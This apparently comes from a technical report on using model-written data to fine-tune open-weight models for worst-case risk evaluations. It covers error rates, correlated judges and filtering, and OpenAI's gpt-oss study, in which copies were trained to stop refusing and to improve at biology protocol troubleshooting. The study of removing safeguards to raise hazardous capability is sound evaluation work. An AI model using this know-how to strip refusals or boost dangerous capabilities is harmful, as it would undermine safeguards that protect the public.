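Woodward and colleagues also sorted the students' mistakes on ten problems where both methods had helped a lot. Factual errors, such as misremembered physics or a misread question, fell from 0.55 per wrong attempt to 0.28 with reward and 0.32 with imitation. Mathematical errors became more common in the remaining wrong attempts. The fall in factual errors under reward is surprising, because this method never shows the student a solution. The student may have picked up some facts from the problem statements, but most of the improvement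 probably came from better use of facts it had already learned.

### Questions from textbooks and web pages

Both methods work best with many questions that have reliable answers. Mathematics and programming have large collections of these, but most sciences do not, so researchers have tried to extract questions and answers from documents.

In *NaturalReasoning*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a model rate web documents by how much reasoning they contained and write 2.8 million questions based on the highest-rated ones. The model added a reference answer where the document supported one. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, then wrote a full response to each question. Yuan and colleagues used these questions and responses to train Llama 3.1 8B as it was before Meta's fine-tuning. After 1.5 million examples, it beat Meta's own fine-tuned version on average across three tests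 of mathematics and science.

At 2.8 million examples, a rival dataset containing only mathematics produced a higher score than the broader dataset on competition mathematics (59.3% against 55.6%), but a lower score on MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many academic subjects (32.0% against 46.7%). Practice at mathematical reasoning did little for the other subjects, so evaluators interested in a laboratory science cannot rely on the existing large mathematical datasets.

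For *MegaScience*, Fan, Wang and Liu (2025) searched 12,800 university-level books for existing exercises instead of having a teacher model invent questions. More than 60% of the mathematics passages contained exercises with answers, but fewer than 10% of passages in other subjects did. As a result, about 65% of the final 651,840 questions are mathematical and only 8% are about biology.

Textbook answers often skip steps, and the questions often refer to a diagram or an earlier page. Fan and colleagues gave each exercise and its source passage to DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, which filled in what was missing and wrote out the reasoning. A smaller model with seven billion parameters averaged 58.3% over 14 tests after training on the rewritten exercises and 13.2% after training on the raw ones. The added reasoning does not explain the whole difference. After training on the raw exercises,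 the smaller model scored 4.3% on the general science tests, several of which were multiple choice. That is worse than guessing, so the raw exercises seem to have damaged its ability to give a usable answer at all.

A narrower comparison gives a much smaller effect. After the main rewriting, a second step added explanations to answers that still lacked them. Leaving out this step lowered the score by one point. That probably understates the value of reasoning, because many answers already had explanations before this step.

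Fan and colleagues also tested whether the teacher, DeepSeek-V3, needs the book. It wrote solutions to 55,000 hard questions both from memory and with the relevant passage, and students trained on the two sets had almost identical overall scores. Solutions from memory led to scores less than a point higher in mathematics. Solutions based on the passage led to scores less than a point higher in general science, perhaps because the passage kept the teacher from inventing facts.

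The size of the student model made more difference. Fan and colleagues trained several open-weight models on a mixture of their exercises and parts of NaturalReasoning and another dataset, then compared each with its developer's own fine-tuned version. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 3.0 points lower than the developer's version, while the one with seven billion scored 2.2 points higher. A newer Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters scored 3.2 points higher. Experiments on small student models may therefore underestimate how much the same data would help a large open-weight model.

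### When the steps are wrong

Attempts selected for their correct final answers can still contain faulty reasoning. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, checked solutions to hard physics questions by three leading models of early 2026. About one in six of the solutions with the right answer (24 of 154) contained a false step. The count is approximate because the physicists and AI reviewers who checked the solutions often disagreed about whether there was an error.

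These questions required an exact answer, which is hard to guess. Multiple-choice questions let more bad reasoning through. On the five-option questions in STaR, a random guess is right a fifth of the time, and some of the successful attempts were circular, stating that the answer must have a certain property, that one option has it, and that this option is therefore the answer. When Zelikman and colleagues made the attempts more random to collect more of them, more bad reasoning passed the filter, and in arithmetic the written steps turned into nonsense. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) found six recurring kinds of flawed solution with right answers. In one, called "Miracle Steps", the model produces a crucial result without intelligible steps leading to it.

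Bad steps may do less harm than this suggests. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) started with 4,618 correct solutions to mathematics problems, written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. The solutions were long and exploratory, with false starts and checks followed by a clean write-up. The researchers deliberately damaged them in various ways, trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version, and averaged each copy's scores on four mathematics tests. For one version, they instead used 4,618 solutions that had reached wrong answers.

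| Solutions the student trained on | Average score, % |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| With wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Correct, with 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| Correct, with all digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Correct, with the exploratory steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| Correct, with the exploratory steps deleted | 49.5 |
| Correct, with the exploratory steps replaced by steps from other problems | 44.5 |

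Training only on solutions with wrong answers still gave about two-thirds of the full benefit. Shuffling the steps removed the entire benefit, although each step was sound by itself. One of the four tests has only 30 problems, so differences of two or three points mean little, but the gap between training on wrong answers and training on shuffled steps is larger than that.

The result with the random digits probably arose because the student already knew the mathematics and only had to learn how to proceed: try something, check it, go back. *Shape of Thought* (2025) suggests that solutions with wrong answers can still teach because many of their steps are right, but that cannot explain this result, since most of the numbers were nonsense. Another of Li and colleagues' experiments supports the first explanation. They let the original student attempt each problem several times and used a perfect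 checker to pick the best attempt. With between 2 and 16 attempts, it did about as well as the trained student did in one, which suggests that training had mostly made good solutions more reliable.

*Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) compared two ways of selecting solutions to simple questions about dates. Student models did 5 to 11% better when trained on every solution that had the right answer than when trained on a set in which people had also checked the reasoning. The paper attributes this to a trade-off between quality and quantity.

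None of these tasks required the student to learn many new facts. When the subject is new to the student, it learns facts as well as a method from the steps. A solution can correctly identify the cold kitchen as the cause but wrongly state that salt feeds yeast, and the student may learn both. Such errors can matter later, since Gekhman and colleagues found that models were more likely to give a wrong answer when their reasoning contained an invented fact. The tolerance for errors that Li and colleagues found in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of similar tolerance in a laboratory subject.

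### Copying the manner of reasoning

Two of the students learned to imitate the style of careful reasoning without getting better at reasoning. The student trained on shuffled steps began more than 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although it had not yet written anything to reconsider. The other, trained on solutions with two-thirds of the exploratory steps deleted, used such words 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as much, but scored 53.5%, lower than the original model.

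Even good reasoning can be hard for a student model to copy. Woodward and colleagues tried three teachers on their easy physics problems. Qwen3-30B-A3B was the worst at physics, but its solutions raised the student's score the most, to 58.4%. Solutions from gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's larger open-weight model, raised it to 50.4%, and solutions from the much larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B raised it to only 47.3%. A mix of all three teachers' solutions gave 50.4%. Woodward and colleagues suspect that the weakest teacher's style was closest to the student's. The gpt-oss solutions were much shorter than the student's own and seldom included checks of earlier steps, while the Qwen3.5 solutions were longer and perhaps too complex for a small model to follow.

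*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) describes the same pattern in tasks where a model takes a series of actions on a computer. GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model, performed the tasks better than the other candidate teachers but was the least effective teacher. On one test, its student scored about five points lower than the student of GLM 4.7, a weaker model. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) proposes starting from the student's own attempts and repairing them with evidence, because a teacher's detailed derivation may be in a form the student struggles to learn.

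The length of the reasoning doesn't reliably predict test scores either. When Li and colleagues trained their student model on short, conventional solutions, it got worse on all four tests. But Fan and colleagues found that longer training answers tended to go with lower scores across several science datasets. They attribute this to poor questions.

A low score after imitation may therefore mean only that the teacher and student were a bad match. Evaluators who try only one strong teacher could underestimate the worst case, because an attacker who happened to choose a weaker teacher with a more suitable style might get better results.

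### Answers that no program can check

The physics checker compared numbers, normally to within a millionth. A hacking exercise is also easy to score, because the model either breaks in or does not, so OpenAI's gpt-oss study could train on transcripts of successful attempts. Many laboratory questions are harder to score, because several causes fit the description, a good answer takes a paragraph, and finding the real cause may take another experiment.

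About 31% of the model-written questions in NaturalReasoning have a reference answer of fewer than ten words. Another 51% have a longer one, often a summary or a few useful clues, and 18% have none.

A model can compare an attempt with a long reference answer and judge whether they agree. Yuan and colleagues did this for 12,349 science questions and kept 7,646. On GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 hard science questions, a student model trained on the smaller set scored 32.2% and one trained on the full set scored 31.8%, a difference of less than one question. Neither student improved much on the untrained model, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether the filter works.

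When a question has no reference answer, a model has to judge the attempts. Yuan and colleagues had the student write 32 attempts at each question and rate whether each was valid. They then trained it to prefer its highest-rated attempt to its lowest-rated one, dropping questions where the best attempt had a poor rating. Its average on two science tests rose from 40.8% to 43.7%. The same training with a separate scoring model gave 43.1%, but a scoring model built for mathematics lowered the average to 39.7%. Treating the most frequent answer as correct lowered it by about as much.

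A student model that judges its own solutions will approve those that repeat its own errors, such as the claim that salt feeds yeast. The training may also make the model a worse judge. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that methods like STaR, which reward only right answers, often harm a model's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

Evaluators can make an open question checkable by turning it into multiple choice. But a teacher model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time. The student model will also practise choosing from a list of causes, whereas a baker trying to explain a dense loaf has to think of the possible causes.

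## How errors enter generated data and how many survive checking

Some generated examples will be wrong even when the source documents cover everything the test asks about. The errors have different causes, and each checking method finds some kinds and misses others.

### Where errors come from

Some errors are already in the source document. An old baking manual may tell the reader to dissolve dried yeast in warm water first, which modern instant yeast does not need. A teacher model that follows the manual will write an outdated answer. Errors also spread between documents. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), a paper on software that extracts data from materials science papers, describes how one wrong value can pass through a chain of citations into several reports, which then seem to confirm each other.

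Questions written by experts contain errors too. Humanity's Last Exam is a widely used set of 2,500 difficult questions. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 of its physics questions and found 16 whose reference answer was incorrect or made no physical sense. Zhai, Wang and colleagues reviewed the whole set in *HLE-Verified* (2026). They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and could not settle the other 689.

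The teacher can also misread a correct document. The dough page says the dough is ready to shape when it has roughly doubled in size, and a teacher might write that it is ready after twice the usual time. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* compares how well models and experts read papers on microbes and cancer. It reports that the models seldom invented anything and that most of their false statements distorted what the paper said.

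The teacher is more likely to invent details when the document leaves a gap, such as a plausible temperature that the dough page does not give. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* reports an extreme case. Three models supplied 300 references to medical papers; 55% contained a mistake, and 28.3% matched no existing publication.

Other faults are in the question. "What makes dough rise slowly?" has at least two right answers, salt and a cold kitchen. If the training set lists only salt, a student that answers "a cold kitchen" gets no reward for a correct answer. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reports that the researchers removed 86 multiple-choice items from a set of generated science questions because two options were both right or nearly equivalent.

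Finally, splitting a document can separate an instruction from its condition. Suppose a manual has the heading "Baking at high altitude", followed by "Use less yeast." If the split falls after the heading, the teacher model receives only the instruction and turns it into advice for every baker. The answer matches the passage word for word, so comparing the two won't reveal the error.

### Measured error rates

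Published error rates for model-written questions and answers range from below 1% to about 40%, and much of the variation arises because the researchers counted different things. At the low end, six doctoral students checked half of *XDomainBench* (2026), a set of science questions, and found problems in 0.4% of the samples. In *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education*, experts judged 6% of AI-written emergency medicine exam questions factually wrong, compared with 4% of those written by people.

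For *SciCUEval*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2025) had a model write questions about scientific papers, tables and databases. Another model removed answers that the source did not support. Experts then reviewed the rest and accepted 90.83%, rejecting about 9% of what the model had let through. They also rejected questions that were unclear or tested the wrong skill, so the share with wrong facts was probably smaller.

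Longer answers give more room for mistakes. *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025) reports that experts in life-cycle assessment, which measures the environmental effects of products, found at least one wrong or misleading statement in 37.2% of model answers. A single error was enough to fail an otherwise good answer. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) examined 40 model-written training answers and found a clearly false claim in 27.5% of them, or 40% on a looser count. The sample was small, and a model did the checking, with nobody confirming its results.

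Harder questions also fail more often. In *VeRA* (2026), experts audited generated mathematics problems. All 220 new variants of existing problems passed, but of 2,299 candidates that the method had made more difficult, 1,733 passed at first and another 454 passed after repairs.

Errors in worked reasoning should be counted separately from errors in answers. An audit of *RealCompanion* (2026), a test built from long real conversations, disputed only 7 of 1,533 reference replies but found that close to a fifth of the written reasons were wrong.

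### What each check misses

The easiest check is to look for the answer in the source. For *ChemQuests*, Amiri and Bocklitz (2025) had GPT-4o write 1,550 question-answer pairs about chemistry papers. A program then searched each paper for the answer, allowing for small differences in wording, and kept the 952 pairs it could match. The researchers read a tenth of these and found that more than 95% were accurate.

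This method cannot detect an error in the paper itself, and the advice to use less yeast would pass. It also rejects correct answers that the teacher put in its own words or assembled from several passages, so many of the 598 rejected pairs may have been correct. Asking the teacher to cite its evidence does not solve the problem, because a model can attach a real citation to a statement that came from somewhere else, as *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work.

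*PaperAnchor* (2026) describes a program that recomputes the numbers AI agents add to research papers. The program caught 11 of 13 errors that people had found, while a model acting as auditor caught 2. But recomputing requires the original data, which textbooks rarely supply.

Evaluators can also ask the teacher the same question several times and keep the answer only if most attempts agree. This removes mistakes that vary between attempts, but not consistent ones. Suppose the teacher gives the right answer 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, and scattered answers otherwise. Choosing the most common answer from thousands of attempts would almost always select the wrong one, which is worse than using a single attempt. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports this effect on hard science problems.

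Reasoning makes the remaining errors more consistent. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without reasoning. When the eight-billion-parameter model got a GPQA Diamond question wrong twice, the two wrong answers matched 65% of the time without reasoning and 77% with it. Reasoning raised the match rate in all ten comparisons, which covered five tests and two model sizes. The models also got fewer questions wrong with reasoning, and the two effects roughly cancelled out, so voting across repeated answers still helped overall.

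Experts can find errors that models miss, but they can read only a sample of a large dataset. They can use the sample to estimate the error rate, but errors in the rest of the dataset remain. If experts check n random examples and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. For the 209 newly generated problems in the *VeRA* audit, this upper limit is about 1.4%.

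Experts also make mistakes. Eight chemists answered 600 questions for *ChemExplain* (2026) without seeing the source papers. They averaged 73.3%, yet their most popular answer matched the official one on 99.7% of the questions. A single chemist working from memory would therefore have disputed many good answers. In *Matter-of-Fact* (2025), a materials scientist disagreed with some of the model's labels, nearly always because he or she had the papers but missed evidence that was hard to find. Agreement rose to 99% after the scientist read the model's explanations, although some of the increase may have been due to persuasion.

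### Why a related judge shares the teacher's mistakes

Because experts are scarce, evaluators often use a second model as a judge. A judge can be too lenient and approve wrong answers, or too strict and reject right ones. Judges given an official answer tend to err by being too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tested models on questions about legislation, a judge with the official answers agreed with human raters in 88.3% of cases, was too strict in 10.8% and was too lenient in 0.9%. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports 66 strict errors and 5 lenient ones in 624 answers, mostly because the reference answers were incomplete.

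New training questions often have no official answer to compare with the teacher's, so the judge has to rely on the document and on what it learned in training. It probably learned from much of the same text as the teacher. For example, some bakers write that salt kills yeast if the two touch in the bowl, although normal amounts only slow the yeast. If both models learned this myth, the teacher may include it in an answer and the judge may approve it.

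In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company made the same errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

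Adding judges therefore helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Their panel had ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, and ρ was 0.206, so it was worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were much more accurate, choosing the better of two responses 91 to 93% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

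When two models tend to make errors on the same examples, checking one with the other catches fewer wrong labels. Suppose one model labels the examples, another checks them, and each is wrong 8% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.64% of examples, and the checker would catch 92% of the wrong labels. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong on about 4.9% of examples, and the checker catches only about 38% of the wrong labels. With two possible labels, two wrong answers always match, so the overlap may be smaller for open questions.

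Mixing strong and weak judges makes their errors more independent but does not always improve their decisions. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones, creating a panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

### The error rate after filtering

The share of errors left in a dataset depends on how many errors the filter catches and how many good examples it discards:

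remaining error rate = e(1 − r) ÷ [e(1 − r) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

Here e is the initial error rate, r is the share of errors the filter catches, and f is the share of good examples it wrongly discards. Suppose 100 of 1,000 examples are wrong (e = 10%), and the filter catches half of the errors (r = 50%) and discards 5% of the good examples (f = 5%). That leaves 50 wrong examples and 855 good ones, so the remaining error rate is 50 ÷ 905, or about 5.5%.

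The table applies the formula to the judges described above, again with an initial error rate of 10%.

| Filter | Errors caught, % | Good examples discarded, % | Remaining error rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 50 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Independent judge that is right 92% of the time | 92 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Equally accurate judge that shares the teacher's errors | 38 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Judge with official answers, from *Beyond Case Law* | 97 | 15 | 0.4 |

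A filter that discards good and bad examples at the same rate shrinks the dataset without lowering its error rate. Repeating a filter may not help either. In the worked example, a second filter with the same rates would lower the error rate from 5.5% to 3.0% if it caught half of the remaining errors. If it missed the same errors as the first, it would remove only good examples, and the error rate would rise to 5.8%.

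The share of errors a filter catches can also vary with the type of question. *Single and Multi-Hop Question-Answering Datasets for Reticular Chemistry with GPT-4-Turbo* (2024) reports that checking caught 84.1% of the invented content in questions that combined several facts, but only 21.7% in questions about a single fact. Evaluators therefore need to measure r and f on a human-labelled sample of their own data.

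### Errors over many steps

Even a low error rate matters when a task has many steps. Suppose a student model is planning how to make croissants in twenty steps, and each step has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty are right is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

so about a third of the plans contain at least one mistake. At 95% per step, only 36% of the plans would be free of mistakes.

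Real errors are rarely independent. If the mistakes cluster in a few bad plans, more than 67% of the plans will be correct. But if the training data always has the same wrong instruction for one step, every plan that includes this step may fail. Some mistakes do little damage, and a baker may notice others in time. The calculation mainly shows why a high score on separate questions is weak evidence that a long procedure will be correct.

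### Training on unfamiliar facts

Training data can harm a model even when all of it is true. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested an old suspicion that teaching a model facts it does not know also teaches it to make things up. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S short questions, such as where a place is located, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer in 170 attempts. They then trained the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

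The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm. With longer training, the model memorised the unknown facts, and its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion to how many of those facts it had learned. After training only on unknown facts, it answered 37.5% of the test questions correctly at the early stopping point and 25.8% at the end. On facts it had originally known well, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

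*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in small open-weight models. Accuracy on well-known facts fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new ones, but stayed stable when the training set contained only familiar facts. The main cause seems to be interference between similar names. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, a model began making mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the new facts used random codes instead of names, even a million of them did almost no damage.

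Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss to about 2 points by penalising the model for drifting away from an earlier copy's answers. The model still learned almost as many new facts. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can make models give more wrong answers, but this harm is largely avoidable. Evaluators who train for a long time without such a safeguard may weaken their student model and mistake the damage for a limit on what it could do.

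These experiments used true facts in short, isolated questions, so they do not show how much a teacher's errors would hurt in a larger, more varied dataset. But an invented fact is also new to the student, so besides being wrong, it could do similar damage. For training by reward, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a wrong reference answer or a faulty checker can make the reward wrong, and the student may then learn to repeat the mistake.

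### Effects on a risk estimate

Errors in the training data usually make the student model look less capable than it would if trained on cleaner data. The effect may be small where the student already knows the subject, as in Li and colleagues' mathematics experiments, and larger where it has to learn facts from the examples. An attacker with a cleaner dataset could therefore train a model that exceeds the evaluators' worst-case estimate.

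Wrong reference answers in the final test also lower the score. Eight leading models scored on average 7 to 10 percentage points higher on Zhai and colleagues' corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam than on the original. The gain was 30 to 40 points on items where the original question or answer was wrong.

A lenient grader has the opposite effect. If a is the student's true accuracy, s the share of right answers the grader accepts and w the share of wrong answers it accepts, then

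measured score = a × s + (1 − a) × w

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a grader that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A student with a true accuracy of 40% would score 54%, while one with a true accuracy of 90% would score only 84%. This grader overstates any accuracy below 75% and understates any above it. Evaluators who have measured s and w on answers graded by people can correct the score:

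a = (measured score − w) ÷ (s − w)

The correction works only if the grader makes errors at the same rates on the student's answers as on the sample. A grader related to the teacher may not, because it may share the mistakes that the student learned from the teacher. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes how this relationship can inflate the student's score. If the student learned from its teacher that salt kills yeast, a grader that makes the same mistake will mark the claim correct, so the error makes the student's advice worse without lowering its score. The sample that people grade should therefore come from the trained student's answers.

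The upward and downward effects can occur in the same evaluation, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Human grading corrects for a lenient grader, but it cannot show how much better the student would have been with cleaner training data. To estimate that, evaluators can have experts correct part of the dataset, then train one copy of the student on the corrected examples and another on the original versions of the same examples. If the first copy scores clearly higher, errors in the data were lowering the student's performance, and the worst-case estimate is too low.

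## What OpenAI's gpt-oss study did with generated data

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues trained copies of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Other OpenAI models wrote part of the training data, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

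### The aim and the training data

Wallace and colleagues studied whether gpt-oss was more dangerous than the models people could already use, and how much more dangerous further training could make it. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for grading such dangers, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could give beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. They assumed an attacker who was skilled in machine learning and could spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

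For biology, the researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss by reward and let it search the web while it reasoned. They combined five kinds of training data:

- public sets of biology questions
- OpenAI's own biology and chemistry questions, some of them prepared with outside specialists
- web research tasks from the training of an earlier OpenAI product
- tasks that made the model helpful-only
- a generated set of laboratory protocols, meaning written instructions for experiments, with deliberate mistakes in them

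OpenAI built the generated set because early experiments had shown that models were furthest behind experts at finding faults in protocols. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had reviewed a draft of the study and urged OpenAI to train on material closer to ProtocolQA, a test of this skill. OpenAI had asked its reviewers to recommend only changes it could make within 14 business days, so such a set can evidently be built quickly. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI approved the text of its review before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

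### Planting a mistake in a recipe

The teacher was o3, then one of OpenAI's most capable reasoning models. It took existing biology protocols from the internet and put mistakes into them, and gpt-oss learned to find the mistakes. The same can be done with a bread recipe:

1. Mix flour, water, yeast and salt.
2. Knead the dough for ten minutes.
3. Leave it in a warm place until it has doubled in size.
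4. Shape it into a loaf and let it rise again for half an hour.
5. Bake it in a hot oven until the crust is brown.

Suppose the teacher changes step 3 to "Leave it in the refrigerator for ten minutes" and records the change. In the training question, the student sees the altered recipe and has to identify the wrong step and correct it. The answer is the original step 3. A program can check the step number, and a model can compare the student's correction with the original wording, so no one involved needs to know how to bake.

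The teacher, o3, doesn't need to be good at finding mistakes either. It scored below the experts on ProtocolQA, but adding an error to a protocol is easier than finding one, and the answer is already known because o3 made the change. The student is rewarded for matching that answer, so it could in principle become better at the task than o3. If it learned by imitating o3's diagnoses instead, it would also learn o3's errors.

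A student that guesses among five steps will pick the altered one a fifth of the time, so training by reward has right answers to reinforce from the start. Asking for the correction as well reduces the reward for lucky guesses.

The recorded answer can still be wrong. If the teacher changes ten minutes of kneading to nine, the bread will be fine, so there is no mistake to find. If the original recipe already had a mistake, a student that points it out gets no reward. Wallace and colleagues do not report how large their generated set was or how many of its examples had such problems.

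### How planted mistakes differ from real ones

A model trained only on recipes with one mistake never learns to say that a recipe is fine. Evaluators can fix this by adding unaltered recipes. It is harder to stop the model from finding the mistake by a shortcut, such as detecting that one step doesn't fit the next or recalling the original recipe.

Real loaves also fail when the recipe is right. The yeast may be old, or the baker may have stopped kneading too early because the dough felt ready. An altered recipe can't represent these causes, because they come from what the baker used and did, not from the written steps.

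Software engineers have worked with planted faults for much longer. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) notes that programs for inserting bugs produce only a few types, which do not necessarily look like bugs people make. In chip design, *BugGen* (2025) says that simple automatic changes produce trivial, repetitive faults, and warns that models trained on them will struggle with the complex faults engineers meet in practice.

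Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*, compared deliberate bugs with accidental ones. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 work on existing software projects, telling it either to insert a bug or to add a new feature. In the second case, they recorded a bug whenever the new code broke one of the project's tests. Most of the deliberate bugs belonged to a few types, while the mix of accidental bugs was closer to that in code written by people. The changes that caused accidental bugs also affected more files, 4.2 on average compared with 1.3 for deliberate ones.

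The accidental bugs were better training material than the deliberate ones. A student model trained on about 1,200 successful repairs of accidental bugs did 2% better than one trained on roughly twice as many repairs of deliberate bugs.

However, Claude Sonnet 4 repaired fewer of the deliberate bugs (54.6%) and the accidental ones (41.4%) than of the real bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test (70.8%). The clearer problem with deliberate bugs is that a model can train on many of them and still rarely encounter the kinds of fault that matter in real work.

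The mistakes in OpenAI's set were deliberate. Accidental ones would be much harder to collect in biology than in software. Software projects have automatic tests that fail when something breaks, but someone would have to carry out a biology procedure, or know enough biology, to notice an accidental mistake in it.

### Two tests of finding faults

Each ProtocolQA question also uses a planted mistake. It presents a published protocol with a serious mistake added, describes what happened when somebody followed it, and asks how to fix it. OpenAI converted 108 of the original multiple-choice questions into harder ones that require short written answers. It also gave the test to 19 scientists with doctorates and at least a year of laboratory experience, whose median score was 42%. OpenAI's main point of comparison was a higher figure, 54%, described in the model card as the experts' consensus score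 and in the study as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

The assessment relied heavily on ProtocolQA. According to METR, o3 had already beaten the experts on OpenAI's three other biology tests, but not on this one. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overstated what models could do, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. One of the outside reviewers recommended excluding the test from the decision because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test provided the same information.

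ProtocolQA has two weaknesses as a test of a model trained on o3's altered protocols. The protocols are public, so a model may have seen the correct versions. The questions also closely resemble the training exercises, so practice with the format could raise the score. After the outside review, OpenAI added a second test, TroubleshootingBench, which people wrote from unpublished material.

For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates wrote out protocols that they had used and that were not available online. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change several steps. They wrote three questions for each protocol, each describing a mistake in carrying it out and the mistake's result. They concentrated on details that people usually learn by doing, such as exactly how to break up a tissue sample. They submitted more than 100 protocols. After other experts reviewed them, OpenAI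 kept 52, which gave 156 questions.

Twelve other scientists with doctorates then answered one question per protocol, and OpenAI tested the models on the same 52 questions. OpenAI used the 80th-percentile expert score, 36.4%, as its threshold.

This makes TroubleshootingBench a better check on the training than ProtocolQA, but still a rough one. With 52 questions, a score of about 36% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The threshold depends mostly on how the best few of the twelve experts did. The mistakes are also still planted, though by people who had done the work and knew what tends to go wrong. A model that does well on the test can find faults that experts think of, which may not include the ones that surprise them.

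### The biology results

The table sets the trained version of gpt-oss against the experts on OpenAI's four main biology tests.

| Test | Expert scores, % | Trained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on biological risks | about 20 | above the experts |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge | 63 (80th percentile), 80 (most common answer) | between the two |
| ProtocolQA | 42 (median), 54 (main comparison) | below both |
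| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4 (80th percentile) | below |

The trained model answered biology questions well, but it was worse than the experts at finding faults in protocols, even after training on the generated set. It scored one percentage point higher than o3 on the multiple-choice questions and lower on the other three tests. In separate tests with SecureBio, the trained versions of gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average.

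Trained gpt-oss was usually more capable than the other open-weight models, but on most of the tests at least one of them did about as well as gpt-oss had before the extra training. The trained model's clearest lead was on TroubleshootingBench, where it did significantly better than the others. The original gpt-oss also had a significant lead there, so the generated set cannot fully explain the result.

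Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not advance them much. In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they said they believed the additional harm from the release "is limited".

### What caused the improvement

Training improved gpt-oss on many of the biology tests, but Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the model no longer refusing and being able to search the web, rather than to the generated data. For example, on the test with long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained model scored higher than the experts.

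On the other tests, the original model seldom refused. OpenAI confirmed that it never refused on the protocol questions, so removing refusals cannot explain any improvement there. The remaining possible causes are web search, the other biology questions and the generated set. OpenAI trained the model on all of these together and reported no score for a copy trained without the generated set, so the published results don't show how much, if at all, o3's altered protocols helped.

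OpenAI writes in its model card that, after the outside review, it tested training data similar to ProtocolQA "to confirm no harmful uplift", and that the findings are in the study. But the study contains no separate figures for this data.

To measure what the generated set contributes, evaluators can train a second copy on everything else and compare the two:

contribution = score after training on all the data − score after training on all the data except the generated set

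Measuring one kind of help by leaving it out can miss its effect when another kind overlaps with it. Suppose a model scores 40% on questions about failed loaves. With web search it scores 46%, with practice on altered recipes it scores 45%, and with both it scores 47%. Leaving out the recipes lowers the combined score by only one point, although on their own they add five. The first comparison shows how much the generated data adds for an attacker who already has web search, and the second shows whether the model learned anything from the data.

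ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Comparing two copies of the model on the same questions reduces the uncertainty, but a gain of two or three points would still be hard to tell from chance. To detect a gain that small, evaluators would need a longer test or several training runs of each kind.

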